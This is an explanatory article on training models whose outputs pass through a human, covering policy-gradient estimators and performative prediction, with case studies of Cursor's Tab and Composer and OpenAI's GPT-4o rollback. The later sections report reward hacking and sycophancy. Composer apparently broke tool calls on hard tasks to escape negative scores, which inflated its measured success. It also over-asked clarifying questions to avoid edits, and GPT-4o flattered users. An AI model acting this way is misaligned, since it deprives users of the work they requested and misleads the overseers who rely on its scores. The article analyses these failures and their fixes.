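# Training the models on either side of a human in the loop

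## Why training stops at the person, and four ways around it

In human-in-the-loop machine learning, people do part of the work and models do the rest. In one common arrangement, a model shows a person something, the person reacts, and a later model acts on the reaction. For example, a chat assistant asks a traveller which airport they meant, and a second model uses the reply to book a flight. The developers mostly care about the end result, such as whether the traveller got the right flight, and they would like every model in the chain to learn from it.

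When a chain contains only neural networks, the standard method is to trace the final error back through each part and adjust that part according to its effect. This requires a formula for every link, and nobody has one for the traveller. The booking program can still learn from the final error this way, but the assistant that asked the question can't. Engineers have four main substitutes, each of which needs a great many responses, gets the direction of improvement systematically wrong, or both.

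### A pipeline with a customer in the middle

Suppose a repair service for washing machines runs on two models. A customer writes that the machine won't drain. The *upstream module* reads this complaint, $x$, and chooses what to put on the customer's screen: a drawing of the machine, on which to tap the spot that looks wrong, or a checklist of symptoms. Whatever appears on the screen is the *message*, $m$. The customer taps or ticks something, and that is the *response*, $r$. The *downstream module* takes the response together with the complaint and picks a spare part for the technician's van. If it is the wrong part, the technician has to come back and the service records a loss $L$ of 1. Otherwise the loss is 0. In symbols:

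$$x \;\rightarrow\; m \sim p_\theta(m\mid x) \;\rightarrow\; r \sim H(r\mid m) \;\rightarrow\; B_\phi(r,x) \;\rightarrow\; L$$

The sign $\sim$ means "is a random draw from". The upstream module has parameters $\theta$ (the adjustable numbers inside it), and $p_\theta(m\mid x)$ is the probability that it picks message $m$ for complaint $x$. The downstream module $B$ has parameters $\phi$. $H(r\mid m)$ is the probability that a customer who sees $m$ responds with $r$. Customers also have information about their machines that neither model has, and $H$ includes the effect of that information on their responses. The service's engineers wrote every other part of this chain, but they can only sample $H$ by showing a customer a message and waiting for a response.

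### Backpropagation, and where it stops

Training starts from a *gradient*, which is a list of slopes, one per parameter. Each slope is the rate at which the average loss rises as that parameter increases and the others stay fixed. The training program computes the gradient, moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats.

*Backpropagation* computes the slopes by working backwards from the loss. If raising a quantity $u$ by one unit raises a later quantity $v$ by three, and raising $v$ by one unit raises the loss by two, then raising $u$ by one unit raises the loss by six. Where $u$ feeds several later quantities $v_1, v_2, \dots$, the program adds up the routes:

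$$\frac{dL}{du} = \sum_i \frac{dL}{dv_i}\,\frac{\partial v_i}{\partial u}$$

Weber, Heess and colleagues (2019), in *Credit Assignment Techniques in Stochastic Computation Graphs*, treat backpropagation as the standard solution to *credit assignment*, the problem of working out how much each part of a system contributed to the result. But Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015), in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, point out that backpropagation suffices only when the loss is a deterministic, differentiable function of the parameters.

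The downstream module meets the precondition. It can be trained on, say, ten thousand finished jobs, each recorded with a complaint, a response and the part that turned out to be right. A recorded response is just an input to $B_\phi$, like the pixels given to an image classifier, so finding the slope of the loss with respect to $\phi$ only requires differentiating through $B$. A loss of 0 or 1 has no useful slope, so in practice the module outputs a probability for each part and trains on a smooth approximation of that loss. The customer's psychology affects this training only by determining which responses appear in the records.

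For the upstream module, the chain rule also needs to know how the response would have changed if the message had been slightly different. The records don't contain this, because each customer saw only one display and we don't know what the same customer would have done with the other. The message also can't be changed slightly when the only options are a drawing and a checklist.

Engineers meet a milder version of the problem when they chain language models with search engines and calculators. These *compound AI systems* are non-differentiable, which rules out joint training by gradients, according to *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026). The problem is milder because an engineer can easily rerun a calculator on another input, but can't go back and see how a customer would have responded to a different one.

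### The score-function estimator

One way around the gap uses the fact that the upstream module picks its message at random, with probabilities that the service knows. Write $Q(x,m)$ for the average loss that follows when customers with complaint $x$ see message $m$:

$$Q(x,m) = \sum_r H(r\mid m)\,L\big(B_\phi(r,x)\big)$$

The quantity to minimise is then the average of $Q$ over complaints and messages:

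$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_m p_\theta(m\mid x)\,Q(x,m)$$

The parameters $\theta$ occur only in $p_\theta$, so the gradient of $J$ is $\mathbb{E}_x \sum_m \nabla_\theta p_\theta(m\mid x)\,Q(x,m)$. That is correct but awkward, because $\nabla_\theta p_\theta$ is not a set of probabilities and so the sum isn't an average that the service could estimate by sampling. The rule for differentiating a logarithm repairs this. Since $\nabla \log p = \nabla p / p$, we have $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$, and putting this in gives

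$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\,L\;\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(m\mid x)\,\big]$$

This is the *score-function estimator*, also known as REINFORCE or the policy gradient. Everything inside the brackets is available, since $L$ comes from the finished job and $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(m\mid x)$ comes from ordinary backpropagation inside the upstream module. $H$ no longer appears in the formula. It still governs which responses come back, but averaging over the customers' actual responses accounts for that. In the general result of Schulman and colleagues, the probability of anything beyond the first random choice "does not need to be known".

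*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) intuitively describes this as supervised learning in which the labels are the actions the model happened to take, weighted by how well they turned out. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that instead of asking how the system would react to a change in the parameters, we ask how strongly the score $\nabla\log p$ correlates with the outcome.

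The score-function formula requires the module to randomise, since a module that always shows the drawing produces no evidence about the checklist. It also requires that $\theta$ not determine which messages are possible. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of the error that results otherwise. If a number is drawn uniformly between 0 and $\theta$, its average is $\theta/2$, so the true gradient is $1/2$, but the formula returns $-1/2$. A learned cut-off that blocks some messages outright could cause the same kind of error.

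Schulman and colleagues built the estimator into a general scheme, the *stochastic computation graph*. It is a diagram of a computation in which some nodes are fixed functions of their inputs and others are random draws. In the repair service, $m$ and $r$ are random nodes, while the chosen part and the loss are fixed functions. From the diagram one can read off the gradient for any parameter: a score-function term for each random node that the parameter directly affects, plus an ordinary backpropagation term for each unbroken path of differentiable functions from the parameter to the loss. For $\theta$ that leaves only the score-function term, for $\phi$ only the ordinary one. If the two modules share weights, the shared weights get both terms, added together. In code this comes down to one line, a surrogate loss

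$$\log p_\theta(m\mid x)\,\hat L + L\big(B_\phi(r,x)\big)$$

where the hat means that the program treats the value as a constant. Ordinary backpropagation on this expression trains both modules at once. The scheme is still in use for pipelines of language models, for instance in *TextResNet* (2026) and *Textual Equilibrium Propagation for Deep Compound AI Systems* (2026).

### What the estimate costs

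An estimate can go wrong in two ways. Its *bias* is the gap between the true value and the average that the estimate would have over many repetitions. Its *variance* measures how widely single estimates scatter around that average. More data reduces the variance but not the bias. The score-function estimator is unbiased under the conditions above, which is an advantage because, as Mohamed and colleagues note, unbiased gradient estimates come with convergence guarantees. However, its high variance is a problem.

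To see how much trouble, let the upstream module of the repair service have a single parameter, the *logit* $\theta$, which sets the probability of showing the checklist to $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. At present $\theta = 0$, so the drawing and the checklist each appear half the time. Suppose the service gets the right part in 60% of jobs where the customer saw the drawing and 70% of jobs where the customer saw the checklist. Counting successes instead of losses is easier here and only flips the sign. The success rate is $0.6(1-p) + 0.7p$, and its slope with respect to $\theta$ is $0.1 \times p(1-p) = 0.025$, which is positive, so the service should show the checklist more often.

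The service doesn't have the two rates, so it must estimate the slope from single jobs. The score $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(m)$ is $+0.5$ for the checklist and $-0.5$ for the drawing. A success with the checklist therefore gives an estimate of $+0.5$, a success with the drawing gives $-0.5$, and a failure gives 0. All three are far from the true slope of 0.025. The variance of one such estimate is the average of its square minus the square of its average: $0.25 \times 0.65 - 0.025^2 = 0.161875$. With a standard error of half the true slope, 0.0125, the estimate would have the right sign about 98 times in 100. Reaching that standard error takes $0.161875 / 0.0125^2 = 1{,}036$ responses for one training step on one parameter.

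The service needs fewer responses if it subtracts a number $b$, called a *baseline*, from every result before multiplying by the score. This doesn't change the estimate's average, because the scores average to zero: $\sum_m p\,\nabla\log p = \nabla \sum_m p = \nabla 1 = 0$. In the example they are $+0.5$ and $-0.5$ equally often. With $b = 0.65$, the overall success rate, the variance falls to $0.25 \times 0.65 \times 0.35 - 0.025^2 = 0.05625$, and 360 responses are enough.

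| How the service scores a job | Variance of one estimate | Responses needed |
|---|---|---|
| Success 1, failure 0 | 0.161875 | 1,036 |
| Success 0, failure −1 | 0.086875 | 556 |
| Success 0.35, failure −0.65 (baseline 0.65) | 0.05625 | 360 |

The middle row contains the same information as the top one and differs only in where the scale has its zero. That zero is arbitrary, and a baseline is a way of choosing it well. According to Schulman and colleagues, the average result is usually a good baseline, and the best one is an average weighted by the squared score. Here the squared score is 0.25 for both displays, so the two averages are equal and no constant baseline can do better than 0.65.

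The estimate of 360 responses is for a favorable case. If the success rates were 0.64 and 0.66, the service would need about 9,100 responses for the same relative precision, even with the baseline. The example also has only two possible messages, whereas a chat reply is made up of hundreds of random choices. The variance tends to grow with the number of these choices, often in proportion.

Weber and colleagues also replace the actual loss with the prediction of a *critic*, a model trained to predict the average loss that follows a message. This removes the random variation between individual customers. With a perfect critic, the checklist would always count as a loss of 0.7 and the drawing as 0.6, and after subtracting 0.65 every job would give the same estimate, 0.025. But a service with a perfect critic would already know which display is better. A real critic is only partly right, and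 its errors bias the gradient.

### The term that goes missing when people adapt

All of this took $H$ as fixed. But customers get used to things, and what they get used to depends on what the upstream module does. So let their habits depend on $\theta$ too, and write $H_\theta(r\mid m)$. Now $\theta$ occurs twice in the average loss, the product rule gives two terms, and the logarithm trick works on each of them:

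$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[L\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(m\mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[L\,\nabla_\theta \log H_\theta(r\mid m)\big]$$

The score-function estimator gives the first term. The second term depends on the derivative of people's habits with respect to the model's parameters. Nobody knows that derivative, so the usual procedure leaves out the second term.

That can defeat the purpose of the training. Suppose many of the repair service's customers are landlords, who tick the checklist more carelessly the more often they get it, so that the checklist's success rate is $0.8 - 0.2p$. At $p = 0.5$ the rate is 0.7, and the records look the same as before. The estimator still returns $+0.025$. But the missing term is $0.5 \times (-0.2) \times 0.25 = -0.025$, so the true gradient is zero. An even mix is already the best, with 65% of jobs going right. Training on the estimator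 alone will keep raising $p$ until every customer gets the checklist and the success rate falls to 60%. Collecting more responses at $p = 0.5$ would not reveal the mistake, because the estimator is biased.

Researchers study such effects under the name *performative prediction*, meaning prediction that changes what it predicts. *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) gives a small example with much the same arithmetic. The loss is $z\theta$, where the data $z$ react to the model and have mean $a_1\theta + a_0$. The best parameter is $-a_0/2a_1$. Gradient descent that ignores the reaction settles, if it settles, at $-a_0/a_1$, twice as far from zero, where the average loss is zero, the same as at $\theta = 0$ with no training. Retraining from scratch on each new batch of data can be worse still, because the parameter can flip forever between the two ends of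 the allowed range. The model at $-a_0/a_1$ is *stable*, meaning that no other model does better on the data that this model produces, but it is not optimal. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows the same gap between stable and optimal policies in reinforcement learning.

Hamaguchi, Hikima and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems*, describe a seller who raises prices because current sales make that look profitable, ignoring the customers the increase will drive away. To estimate the missing term, they deploy copies of the model with one parameter nudged up or down, measure how the data shift, and combine the shift with the known loss. Izzo and colleagues instead compare versions of the model that were deployed anyway. Both methods assume that the reactions follow a known family of distributions, such as the normal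 or the Poisson. The first method needs two extra deployments per parameter per step, which would be manageable for the repair service with its one logit but infeasible for a language model with billions of parameters.

The problem is harder when people adjust gradually, as *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) assumes. Their responses to today's model then partly reflect habits from earlier ones, so a short experiment would miss most of the landlords' carelessness.

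### A stand-in for the person

Another way around the gap is to train through a *learned user model*, a network that predicts the customer's response from the message. The service fits this network to its records and backpropagates through it as though it were the customer. The method in *Learning Representations by Humans, for Humans* (Hilgard, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2019) alternates between showing people the current messages to refit the user model to their decisions, and using that model to improve the upstream module. The refitting is necessary because a changed module produces new messages, on which the old user model may be inaccurate. The user model only has to be good enough near the current messages to point the training in a useful direction. The method assumes that people's habits are fixed or have finished changing.

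A stand-in can easily be queried many times, so bias replaces variance as the main worry. It can predict responses well and still have the wrong slopes. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026), a Google Research paper, makes the related point that no learned simulator is a perfect copy, and that a policy trained inside one can exploit the differences.

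One can also use a stand-in without differentiating through it. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge whether a short text came from a human or an AI, using a language model's hints about what to look for. With untrained hints, 2,452 volunteers made 21,263 judgements and got 51.3% right, barely above chance. The researchers trained small networks to predict these judgements. The networks correctly predicted 71.0% of judgements on unseen texts, against an estimated ceiling of 72.9% for any predictor that knows only the text and the hints (a rough estimate, based on about four judgements per pairing of text and hints). The researchers then froze the networks and trained the language model Qwen 3.6 with a score-function method, rewarding it according to the predicted chance that a reader would judge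 correctly.

For each text, Qwen wrote eight sets of hints, and their average reward served as the baseline. A stand-in makes this possible, since a real reader can hardly judge the same text afresh eight times. The test was a randomised experiment with real people, in which readers with the trained hints got 63.7% right. The 51.3% came from an earlier stage of the project, so hints from other training methods in the same experiment are a cleaner comparison. Shu and colleagues' hints beat those by 8 to 12 points.

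### A target for each module

With *separate objectives*, no gradient has to pass through the person. The service trains the upstream module on its own target, such as customers' ratings of the displays, and trains the downstream module on recorded responses. This takes few resources, and both targets can have low variance. The choice of target introduces bias, because the display that customers rate highest may not be the one that gets the right part into the van.

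The most common target for a model that advises people is its own accuracy. This target implicitly assumes that the person copies the advice every time. If the message $m$ is a recommended decision and the response $r$ is the decision the person takes, copying means that $H(r\mid m)$ puts all its probability on $r = m$. The loss after the person then equals the model's own error rate. Hilgard and colleagues write ordinary predictive advice as this special case of their framework.

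A formula in *Beyond AI advice* (2026) shows what the assumption hides. Let $p_H$ be the person's accuracy alone and $p_{AI}$ the adviser's. Let $h$ be the rate at which the person takes correct advice when they would have been wrong, and $f$ the rate at which they take wrong advice when they would have been right. The accuracy of the final decision is

$$p_H\,p_{AI} + p_H(1-p_{AI})(1-f) + (1-p_H)\,p_{AI}\,h$$

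If the person takes all advice, $h = f = 1$ and the whole expression reduces to $p_{AI}$. For anyone else, $h$ and $f$ matter too. Take a person who is right 70% of the time alone. An adviser with 85% accuracy, whose good and bad advice look much alike ($h = 0.6$, $f = 0.5$), brings the pair to about 80%. An adviser with 80% accuracy whose mistakes are easier to spot ($h = 0.8$, $f = 0.2$) brings it to about 86%. Training for accuracy would choose the worse one. (The numbers are invented, but nothing about them is exotic.)

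Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, trained advisers to improve the pair's result rather than the adviser's own accuracy. They modelled the person with a simple rule. The person accepts the advice if the model's stated confidence is above a threshold, and otherwise solves the problem alone, with a penalty for the effort. With the penalties they used, the threshold was 75%. Below it, the adviser's accuracy doesn't affect the pair's result. On one synthetic dataset, a linear model trained this way lost 16.5 points of accuracy, but the pair's measured payoff rose from 0.593 to 0.654. On hospital mortality data, the measured payoff fell from 0.8 to 0.765, even though the expected payoff that the training optimised went up. The case against training only for accuracy is therefore sound in principle, but this method was unreliable.

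Bansal and colleagues also ran into a problem that has little to do with their particular rule. Freshly initialised models were unsure about nearly everything, so the simulated person ignored them and the gradient was zero. The team had to start from a model already trained for accuracy. An upstream module gets no training signal from messages that nobody acts on, so it may need a separate objective to make its messages useful enough to act on.

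### Learning while people use the system

*Interactive reinforcement learning* keeps real people in the loop while the model changes. *HAIM-DRL* (2024), on autonomous driving, lists three ways people can contribute: evaluating what the model did, demonstrating the task, or intervening. In one set-up from *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2020), a person holds down a trigger to take over a vehicle, the vehicle carries out the person's actions, and a separate process updates the model on those actions in real time. Demonstrations and interventions give the model the right action directly, so it can learn by imitation. In the repair service, the customer never shows which display would have been best. The only feedback is how the job went, so training must again rely on the score-function estimator.

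The interactive schedule adds fresh data. The estimator averages over messages that the current $p_\theta$ produces, so it needs *on-policy data*, which are responses to the version of the module that is about to be updated. Last month's records contain responses to an older version. The drawback is that every training step has to wait for people to respond, a few hundred of them even in the two-display example.

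Fresh responses reflect people's changing habits, which a frozen stand-in does not, but they don't solve the problem of adaptation. In the example with the careless landlords, a service that gathered new responses after every step would see the checklist's success rate fall from 70% towards 60%. At each step the checklist would still do slightly better than the drawing, so the service would end up showing the checklist to everyone. The code editor Cursor trains on this kind of schedule, with its users' reactions to suggested code as the reward.

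## A coding assistant trained on its users' reactions

Cursor has two AI systems that learn from their users. Tab suggests the next edit while a developer types. Composer is an *agent*, a model that carries out longer requests by reading files, editing them and running commands. The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor* reports that SpaceX has since bought the company for $60 billion, and *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the editor is now called Grok Build. The published results for both systems are Cursor's own figures.

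### A reward of zero for silence

*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) explains how Tab learns. Each time a developer types a character or moves the cursor, the model reads the surrounding code and either shows a suggestion or shows nothing. It does this more than 400 million times a day. The developer can accept a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. In the notation of the repair service, the code is $x$, the suggestion or lack of one is the message $m$, and the keystroke is the response $r$.

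Too many of Cursor's suggestions were wrong, and wrong suggestions distract people. In 2022, GitHub Copilot, a competing assistant, filtered its suggestions with a separate small statistical model. This filter had 11 inputs, such as the programming language and whether the developer had accepted the last suggestion, and Copilot showed nothing when the filter's score was below 15%. A filter can only hide bad suggestions, and Cursor's engineers wanted their model to stop producing them, so they trained it with the score-function estimator.

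In their example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and silence earns 0. If the developer would accept with probability $p$, showing the suggestion earns on average

$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

This is above zero exactly when $p$ is above 25%, so a model that maximises the reward will make a suggestion above that threshold and make none below it. Rewards of $1-c$ and $-c$ would put the threshold at $c$. Whoever chooses 25% judges that one accepted suggestion makes up for three rejected ones. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also depends on a suggestion's length and on jumps to other places in the code.

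The model never has to output $p$. Let $q$ be the probability that it shows a given suggestion, controlled by a logit as in the repair service. The slope of the average reward is then $q(1-q)(p-0.25)$. At $q = 0.5$, the slope estimate is $+0.375$ if the developer accepts the suggestion, $-0.125$ if the developer rejects it, and 0 if the model doesn't show it. For a suggestion that one developer in ten would accept, the estimates average $-0.0375$, so training makes the model less likely to show it.

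### Fresh data, or corrected data

Because the estimator needs on-policy data, every update makes the records on file out of date, or *off-policy*.

Suppose Tab can offer either a long completion, which developers accept 30% of the time, or a short one, which they accept 40% of the time. Their average rewards are 0.05 and 0.15, so training should favour the short one. The current model offers each half the time, and the true slope towards the short one is $+0.025$. But if the records come from an older model that offered the long one 90% of the time, the same formula gives

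$$0.9 \times 0.05 \times (-0.5) + 0.1 \times 0.15 \times 0.5 = -0.015$$

The sign is wrong. The long completion earns less each time but appears nine times as often, so its small rewards add up to a bigger push. (Subtracting the average reward as a baseline repairs the sign in this example, but the estimate is still only about a third of the true slope.)

Cursor's answer is to collect new data quickly. When the post appeared, Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a new version and gather the responses for the next training step. At 400 million requests a day, that is about 33 million requests in two hours.

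YouTube had the same problem some years earlier but couldn't solve it that way. Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, trained a model that picks from millions of videos, with a reward based on clicks and viewing time. They made many updates between deployments, and much of their data came from other recommenders, so they multiplied each term of the estimator by an *importance weight*, the probability of the recommendation under the new model divided by its probability under the recommenders that produced the data. In the example above, the weights would be $0.5/0.9 \approx 0.56$ for the long completion and $0.5/0.1 = 5$ for the short one. With these weights, the formula gives the correct $+0.025$.

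Chen and colleagues illustrate the size of the problem with a simulation of ten items worth 1 to 10 points. The old policy favours the worst items and averages 4 points. A new policy trained on its records without correction averages only 5.5, because it largely imitates the old one. With correction, the new policy learns to pick the best item and scores 10.

The correction raises the variance, since a few rare recommendations can carry very large weights. YouTube capped the weights at about 20, which brings back some bias. When the team raised the cap to about 148, viewing time fell by 0.52%. In live tests, the basic correction had no significant effect on viewing time but raised the number of videos viewed by 0.53%. A further correction, which accounts for a page showing many videos at once, raised viewing time by 0.85%. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE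 with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) extends the method to several recommendations in a row by multiplying their weights. This makes the variance even harder to control, because the product can grow quickly (five weights of 2 multiply to 32).

Cursor's fast cycle avoids these weights. The resulting Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and developers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since $0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$, developers probably accepted about as many suggestions as before, and nearly all of the gain came from making fewer wrong suggestions. This helps developers concentrate, and it's the behavior the reward encourages, but it isn't evidence that the model writes better code.

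### The same model before and after the reply

Composer has longer exchanges with its users. A developer asks for a change, Composer edits some files or asks a question, the developer replies, and Composer continues. The modules upstream and downstream of the developer are the same network with the same parameters.

Most of Composer's training uses simulated coding sessions, according to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Cursor also trains it on live users, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026). They argue that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it, and that training on real users removes the error that comes from simulating them. Each cycle collects billions of tokens (word fragments) of interaction with the current version, turns the users' reactions into rewards and updates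 the weights. The new version must pass a set of tests before release. The whole cycle takes about five hours, which keeps the data on-policy or nearly so. Even then, Jackson and colleagues call the objective noisy and say it needs large batches.

They compared versions of Composer 1.5 in a randomised test on users. Edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and waiting time fell by 10.3%. They don't report the underlying rates or the number of users, so it's hard to know how much the two smaller changes matter. Both are improvements, though, and a user keeping an edit is better evidence of its value than a keystroke.

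Write $a$ for what Composer does after the reply and $R$ for the reward. If developers' habits stay fixed, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[R\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(m\mid x) + \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(a\mid x,m,r)\big)\Big]$$

Here both modules get a score-function term, because the model also samples its later actions. The developer's term drops out, as before. The same $R$ multiplies both remaining terms, so if Composer asks a good question and then makes a bad edit, training makes both less likely. The estimate is still right on average, since good questions lead to good edits more often than bad questions do, but it can take many sessions for the difference to show.

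Long sessions make this worse. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026) gives the example of a model that calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error message, and goes on to make hundreds of valid calls, so the mistake hardly changes the final reward. Cursor inserts a hint at the faulty step, such as a list of the available tools, and trains the model, at that step only, to produce the same probabilities without the hint as it does with it. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses the user's next message as the hint. It compares the model's original response with what the model would have done if it had seen that message, and trains on the difference. On real conversations, this improved instruction-following without a separate reward model. The method relies on the user's message to identify faults, so it doesn't correct those the user misses.

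### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Both failures that Jackson and colleagues report are cases of *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its measured reward without serving the intended purpose. In both, training did not penalize the action that caused the bad result.

The first concerned invalid tool calls. Cursor originally discarded every example that contained one, and Composer then began to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

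If Composer completes a task 20% of the time, and success earns $+1$ and failure $-1$, an honest attempt earns $0.2 - 0.8 = -0.6$ on average. (Cursor has not published the real values.) A broken call also leaves the task undone, so it should earn $-1$. But a discarded example contributes nothing to the gradient, as if its reward were 0, which is better than $-0.6$.

Let $u$ be the probability of a broken call, again controlled by a logit. If broken calls are discarded, the average estimate for that logit is $+0.6\,u(1-u)$, so $u$ rises. If they are scored at $-1$, the average estimate is $-0.4\,u(1-u)$, so $u$ falls. In the first case, $u$ rises even though broken calls are never rewarded, because training makes honest attempts less likely and the lost probability shifts to broken calls. This can happen without any intention on the model's part, although Jackson and colleagues describe the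 model as breaking the calls deliberately.

Tab can also avoid a penalty, by design, because it can stay silent for a reward of 0 when a suggestion would probably fail. With these rewards, the discarding rule let Composer do the same on any task with less than a 50% chance of success, but this left the developer without the work they had requested.

The rule would also have inflated the measured success rate. If Composer completes 90% of 50 easy tasks and 20% of 50 hard ones, it succeeds on 55 of the 100. If it instead breaks its calls on all the hard tasks, only the easy ones stay in the data, so the measured success rate rises to 90% even though the number of successes falls to 45. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples.

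In the second failure, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, so code it didn't write couldn't count against it. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of what the engineers call a quirk in the reward, it wasn't penalized for asking too often. Its rate of editing would have dropped steeply if the engineers hadn't noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

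The quirk is unspecified, but a simple reward rule can produce the same effect. Suppose an edit earns $+1$ if the developer keeps it and $-1$ if not, and a question earns 0 on its own turn. Let $s$ be the chance that the developer keeps an edit made now, and $s'$ the chance after an answer. Editing now earns $2s-1$ on average, so asking looks better whenever $s$ is below 50%. This comparison leaves out $s'$, so it doesn't account for how much the answer would help, which is the whole reason to ask.

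Proper accounting would credit the question with the later edit and charge a cost $c$ for the interruption. Asking is then worthwhile when

$$2(s' - s) > c$$

With $c = 0.1$ and $s = 0.4$, a question is well worth asking if it raises the chance to 0.8, but not if it raises it only to 0.42. Under the faulty reward, both questions look equally good. If Cursor also subtracted the average reward of all edits as a baseline, the problem could get worse, because that average would rise as the riskiest edits disappeared, and the next riskiest would start to look bad. That would fit the description of an incentive that never reverses, though this explanation is only a guess.

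### What the reaction leaves out

Even a reward without such loopholes measures the developer's reaction, which depends only partly on how good the code is. A developer who accepts a plausible line with a bug in it gives Tab the full 0.75. A good suggestion can also be counted as rejected. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of Tab's training that counts a suggestion as rejected if the developer doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. If someone reads carefully for 12 seconds and then presses Tab, the suggestion is still recorded as rejected.

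How much harm comes from training on users' reactions depends on what the users can see. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) let small language models work by day and trained them each night on the attempts that simulated users seemed to approve of. In a customer-service test, the users could see the conversation but not the database that showed whether the job was done. A separate model classified their reactions correctly, yet 80% of the attempts it picked for training were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. Classifying reactions more accurately can't fix this, because the customers couldn't see whether the job was done.

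In a simulated shop where users did know the outcome, three of five models collapsed after the first night because their training data included one to three failures that polite users had ended with a warm thank-you. Across 97 runs in the shop, a higher share of failures in the training data strongly predicted worse final performance (a rank correlation of $-0.81$). These models had at most 1.7 billion parameters and learned from very few examples, so Cursor's models are probably far less fragile. Still, a developer is often in the customer's position, able to read the code but unable to see how it will behave under load next month.

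The model also can't learn about suggestions it never shows. Suppose developers would accept a certain kind of suggestion 60% of the time, but Tab shows it only once in a thousand opportunities. The slope $q(1-q)(p-0.25)$ is then about 250 times smaller than at $q = 0.5$, so the mistake could last a very long time, and at $q = 0$ it would last forever. YouTube dealt with this by adding some randomness to the recommendations for 5% of its users and training on the results, which raised viewing time by 0.07%.

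*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system used at Tencent that also learns when developers don't react to a suggestion. It records the code around the cursor and, later, the code the developer eventually leaves there. A language model trims that code to the length of one suggestion, and the assistant learns to produce it through ordinary supervised training. This works whether the developer accepted the suggestion, rewrote it or never saw one, and it doesn't need on-policy data. Over five months, the acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The assistant's share of all code rose less, from 35.2% to 38.3%.

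Echo has its own biases. A flawed suggestion that a developer accepts and leaves in place becomes part of the next training target. Dong and colleagues also worry that the final code may be a quick compromise. Too many examples that teach the model to suggest nothing made it overly cautious, so they had to limit these to about one for every ten others in a set of 50,000.

Harms that appear after the feedback is collected don't affect training. Composer gets most of its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, and YouTube added up its rewards over 4 to 10 hours. If a shortcut in the code causes an outage months later, no training step will penalize the shortcut. Cursor expects agents to work alone for longer, which would make feedback rarer but more informative, since developers would be judging a finished result. But Dong and colleagues point out that when feedback is collected over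 days or weeks, it becomes hard to tell which of the assistant's many proposals contributed to the final code.

### Whether users expose the cheating

Jackson and colleagues respond to some of this. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, but real users are trying to get something done and object when it doesn't happen. In live training, "each attempted reward hack essentially becomes a bug report". They argue that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model.

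The argument depends mostly on that "if". The reply is convincing for failures that users notice quickly and that show up in the reward. Users presumably noticed the broken tool calls, but Cursor was discarding those examples. Engineers discovered the excess questions by monitoring the editing rate, which the reward from live use was driving down.

OpenAI had a more public failure in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, because the model had become *sycophantic*: it flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and described thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a normal part of how OpenAI trains its models. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its later statement, reports that the update added a reward signal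 based on these ratings, which OpenAI thinks probably amplified the problem. But the update also changed how the model used memory and fresh data, among other things. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that the changes together had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI published no experiment that separates the causes, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed.

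Users' ratings can be a useful signal and still teach a model to flatter if they are given too much weight. Suppose the primary reward scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users rate them 0.5 and 0.9. The frank answer gets the higher total reward as long as the ratings have less than a third of the weight. Above a third, training favours the flattering answer.

OpenAI's user tests didn't expose the problem before release. The small group who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update based on the users' response. It finished the rollout on April 25 and began to withdraw the update on April 28, after two days of monitoring early usage and feedback from a much larger public. This partly supports Cursor's reply, since wide use did reveal the fault within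 days. But users' approval of single answers had helped to get the update released, and OpenAI said afterwards that it would block launches because of testers' doubts even when the user tests looked good.

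## Charts, loan advice and compressed images trained through a model of the viewer

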